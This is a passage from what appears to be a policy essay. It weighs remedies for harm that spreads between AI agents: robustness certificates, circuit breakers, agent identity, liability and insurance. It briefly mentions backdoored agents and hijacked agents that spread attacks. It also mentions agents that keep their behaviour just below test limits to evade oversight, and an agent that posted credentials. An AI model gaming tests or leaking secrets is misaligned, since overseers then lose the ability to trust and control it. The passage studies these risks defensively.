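If a single exploitable agent can do wide harm, as in a tightly spaced platoon, a minimum robustness rule achieves little until almost every agent complies. Reducing the 65% to 1% would require 99.99% compliance. If wide harm requires ten exploitable agents, even 95% compliance reduces the risk of it from near-certain to small.

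Contagion can also be stopped without full compliance. If each infected agent contacts four others, as the infected cameras did, 80% compliance would be enough to end an outbreak, provided that the standard covers the attack.

These figures probably overstate the rule's benefit, because the agents that escape it are unlikely to be typical. Owners who skip a test are often those whose agents would fail it, and attackers look for those agents. Somebody who builds an agent to attack others will not apply for a certificate.

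### Objections to a universal minimum

Robustness is hard to measure. If 3,000 attacks on an agent all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attacks would succeed, but only for the kinds of attack they tried. Jenkins and colleagues add that agents behave differently in a chain with other agents than when tested alone. Ordinary tests can also miss hidden triggers, like the backdoor in the traffic controller. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed limit, so they want overseers to keep some measures secret.

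A rule can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring specific precautions instead of a general score. Laws against shared factory passwords, for example, remove a weakness that anybody can check for without measuring how secure a camera is. For agents, an owner could show that the stop command works, that the agent holds no passwords it doesn't need, and that it can't spend more than a set amount without a person's approval. Other precautions belong in the software around the model. Tomašev and colleagues cite a system called CaMeL, which controls where data may flow, so an attacker who fools the model still can't send data where the rules forbid it. These requirements would cover only known weaknesses, but regulators could start to enforce them before anyone has solved the measurement problem.

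Standards also go out of date when people find new ways to exploit old flaws, as they did with PHP. Like trading programs, agents can change a great deal between yearly tests. Tomašev and colleagues propose repeated testing, which is part of the answer. A certificate could also lapse whenever the owner changes the model or connects new tools. Jenkins and colleagues list questions that anyone setting up such a system would have to settle, including who watches for changes after approval and who may suspend it.

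If a regulator suspends the certificate of a model that runs 40% of the agents in a market, it stops all of those agents at once, much like the robotaxis' safe stop in Wuhan. Unless an attack is already under way, it would be safer to reduce the agents' permissions first and then withdraw the agents in stages.

A minimum standard is harder to enforce on foreign agents and agents built on downloaded models. A regulator can't easily inspect an agent that somebody abroad runs on a private computer, and nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. The alternative is to check agents when they try to enter a shared environment, rather than when they are built. When Kunreuther and Heal wrote, El Al was the only airline that searched bags arriving from other carriers, so it did not have to trust anyone else's search. An exchange or a payment company can refuse any agent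 without a certificate, wherever it comes from, but this works much less well for public websites.

The cost would fall hardest on small developers. A $100,000 test adds 10 cents per customer for a company with a million customers, and $1,000 for a company with a hundred. Tomašev and colleagues want smaller developers to have lighter disclosure duties, which is sensible, but exempting them from the minimum itself would leave the most important gap. If their agents make up 5% of the population, the exemption alone leads to the results in the 5% column of the table above. Paying for their tests with public money would be a better way to help them. Regulators could also test common components once for everyone, or admit uncertified agents with very narrow permissions.

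A single standard may also make agents more alike, if only a few models pass and everybody builds on those. Suppose ten designs, each with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, are replaced by two certified designs with a 2% chance each. Each agent is now safer, but if wide harm occurs when 30% of agents fail, the chance of wide harm rises from 1.2% to 4%, because a flaw in either design is enough to cause it. Nagaraj and Lee add that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as more agents depend on it. In their example, an attacker who wants money turns to the shared model once 36 agents rely on it, and one who mainly wants disruption does so once five do.

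A minimum robustness rule could reduce the variety of agent designs in use, depending on how regulators write it. A rule that specifies what an agent must withstand, but leaves the method open, keeps more designs in use than one that prescribes particular software.

### Which remedy suits which route

A minimum standard is one of several ways to limit the harm one agent can do to others, but it is not the best one for every route that harm can take.

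| Remedy | Amplification | Contagion | Common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal minimum | Little help | Strong, even with gaps | Only for flaws that testers know |
| Limits in the environment | Strongest | Gain time | Limit the damage |
| Identity and permissions | Limit each agent's mistakes | Strong if credentials are separate | Limit the damage |
| Liability | Weak, because blame is hard to divide | Weak, because the source is hard to trace | Strong if the maker can pay |
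| Insurance | Useful for frequent, separate accidents | Weak | Weak, because all claims arrive together |
| Stricter duties for agents with more reach | Useful at central points | Useful at central points | Strong for shared suppliers |

Amplification does most of its damage through agents that are working normally, so testing each agent tends to miss it. Limits in the environment don't depend on anyone having found a defect. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" for agent markets, similar to trading halts. These would trigger when the number of transactions jumps suddenly or one group of agents takes most of a resource. They would first slow service or raise charges for the agents concerned, and could eventually pause everything that isn't essential. Starting small matters because a full pause also stops agents that are doing useful work.

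A pause can't undo earlier acts. An exchange can cancel a trade afterwards, but nobody can recall a leaked password. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, monitoring and intervention don't lower the risk of an irreversible and instantaneous act, so owners have to remove the agent's ability to commit it. This result follows largely from their assumption that any review comes too late. In practice, a bank can hold a payment until someone approves it, although approval works less well when agents make thousands of payments an hour.

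One way to follow that advice is to restrict an agent's permissions, for example by preventing a laboratory robot from carrying out dangerous procedures. In Reid and colleagues' hypothetical factory, a spending limit would have stopped the purchasing agent from ordering materials for 105,000 units on its own.

Identifying agents makes their permissions enforceable. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to carry an unforgeable identifier linked to a verified legal owner. The market could then limit each agent to what its registered role requires and exclude it if it misbehaved. NIST has also taken up the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

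But having an identity does not make an agent trustworthy. A hijacked agent keeps its valid credentials, like the platoon member that reports a false speed. The most important protection against contagion is that different groups of agents don't share credentials. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an attack with a reproduction number of 2 reached 80% of an undivided group of agents if it started in a well-connected place. When they split the agents into 16 isolated segments, it reached 5%. A single shared login system may let an attacker enter all 16 segments, in which case the attack still reaches 80%.

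In theory, liability would make owners count the harm they do to others. In the two-owner example, an owner who had to pay for the neighbour's losses would find protection worth buying at any price up to 70. The difficulty is proving who caused a loss. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had carried the bomb and where it came from. Courts may also limit liability. Kunreuther and Heal quote an American ruling that somebody who carelessly starts a fire must compensate the owner of the first building, but not the owners of buildings to which it spreads. Under a similar rule for agents, whoever caused a contagion would not have to pay for most of the damage.

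Liability suits common flaws better, because thousands of identical failures can be traced to one maker. A large maker can pay damages, though a small one may go bankrupt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps because, as Jenkins and colleagues explain, it lets courts treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable without proof of fault.

Insurers could refuse to cover unsafe agents, and markets could refuse agents without cover. But an insurer that covers only one of the two owners can't offer a discount large enough to pay for protection, which costs 15 and lowers the client's expected claims by only 10 while the neighbour stays unprotected. An insurer that covers both could require both to protect, and save 60 on each. In practice, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers have so far struggled with this kind of coordination. Insurers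 also depend on claims being independent, and a shared flaw makes every client claim in the same week. They could learn little about this risk from past claims because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, most recorded attacks come from criminals after money and are small compared with a system-wide disaster.

Stricter duties for agents with more reach would concentrate effort where a failure does the most harm. Britain's plan to designate AI suppliers takes this approach, as do, more crudely, state laws that apply only to large developers. But nobody may know an agent's reach in advance. The OpenAI agent that posted Hugging Face credentials in July was one of tens of thousands in the same test and had no special authority. Any measure of reach also has to cover makers, not just individual devices. No single camera infected by Mirai could do much harm, so a duty based only on each camera's reach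 would have exempted them all and failed to address the passwords their makers reused across devices.
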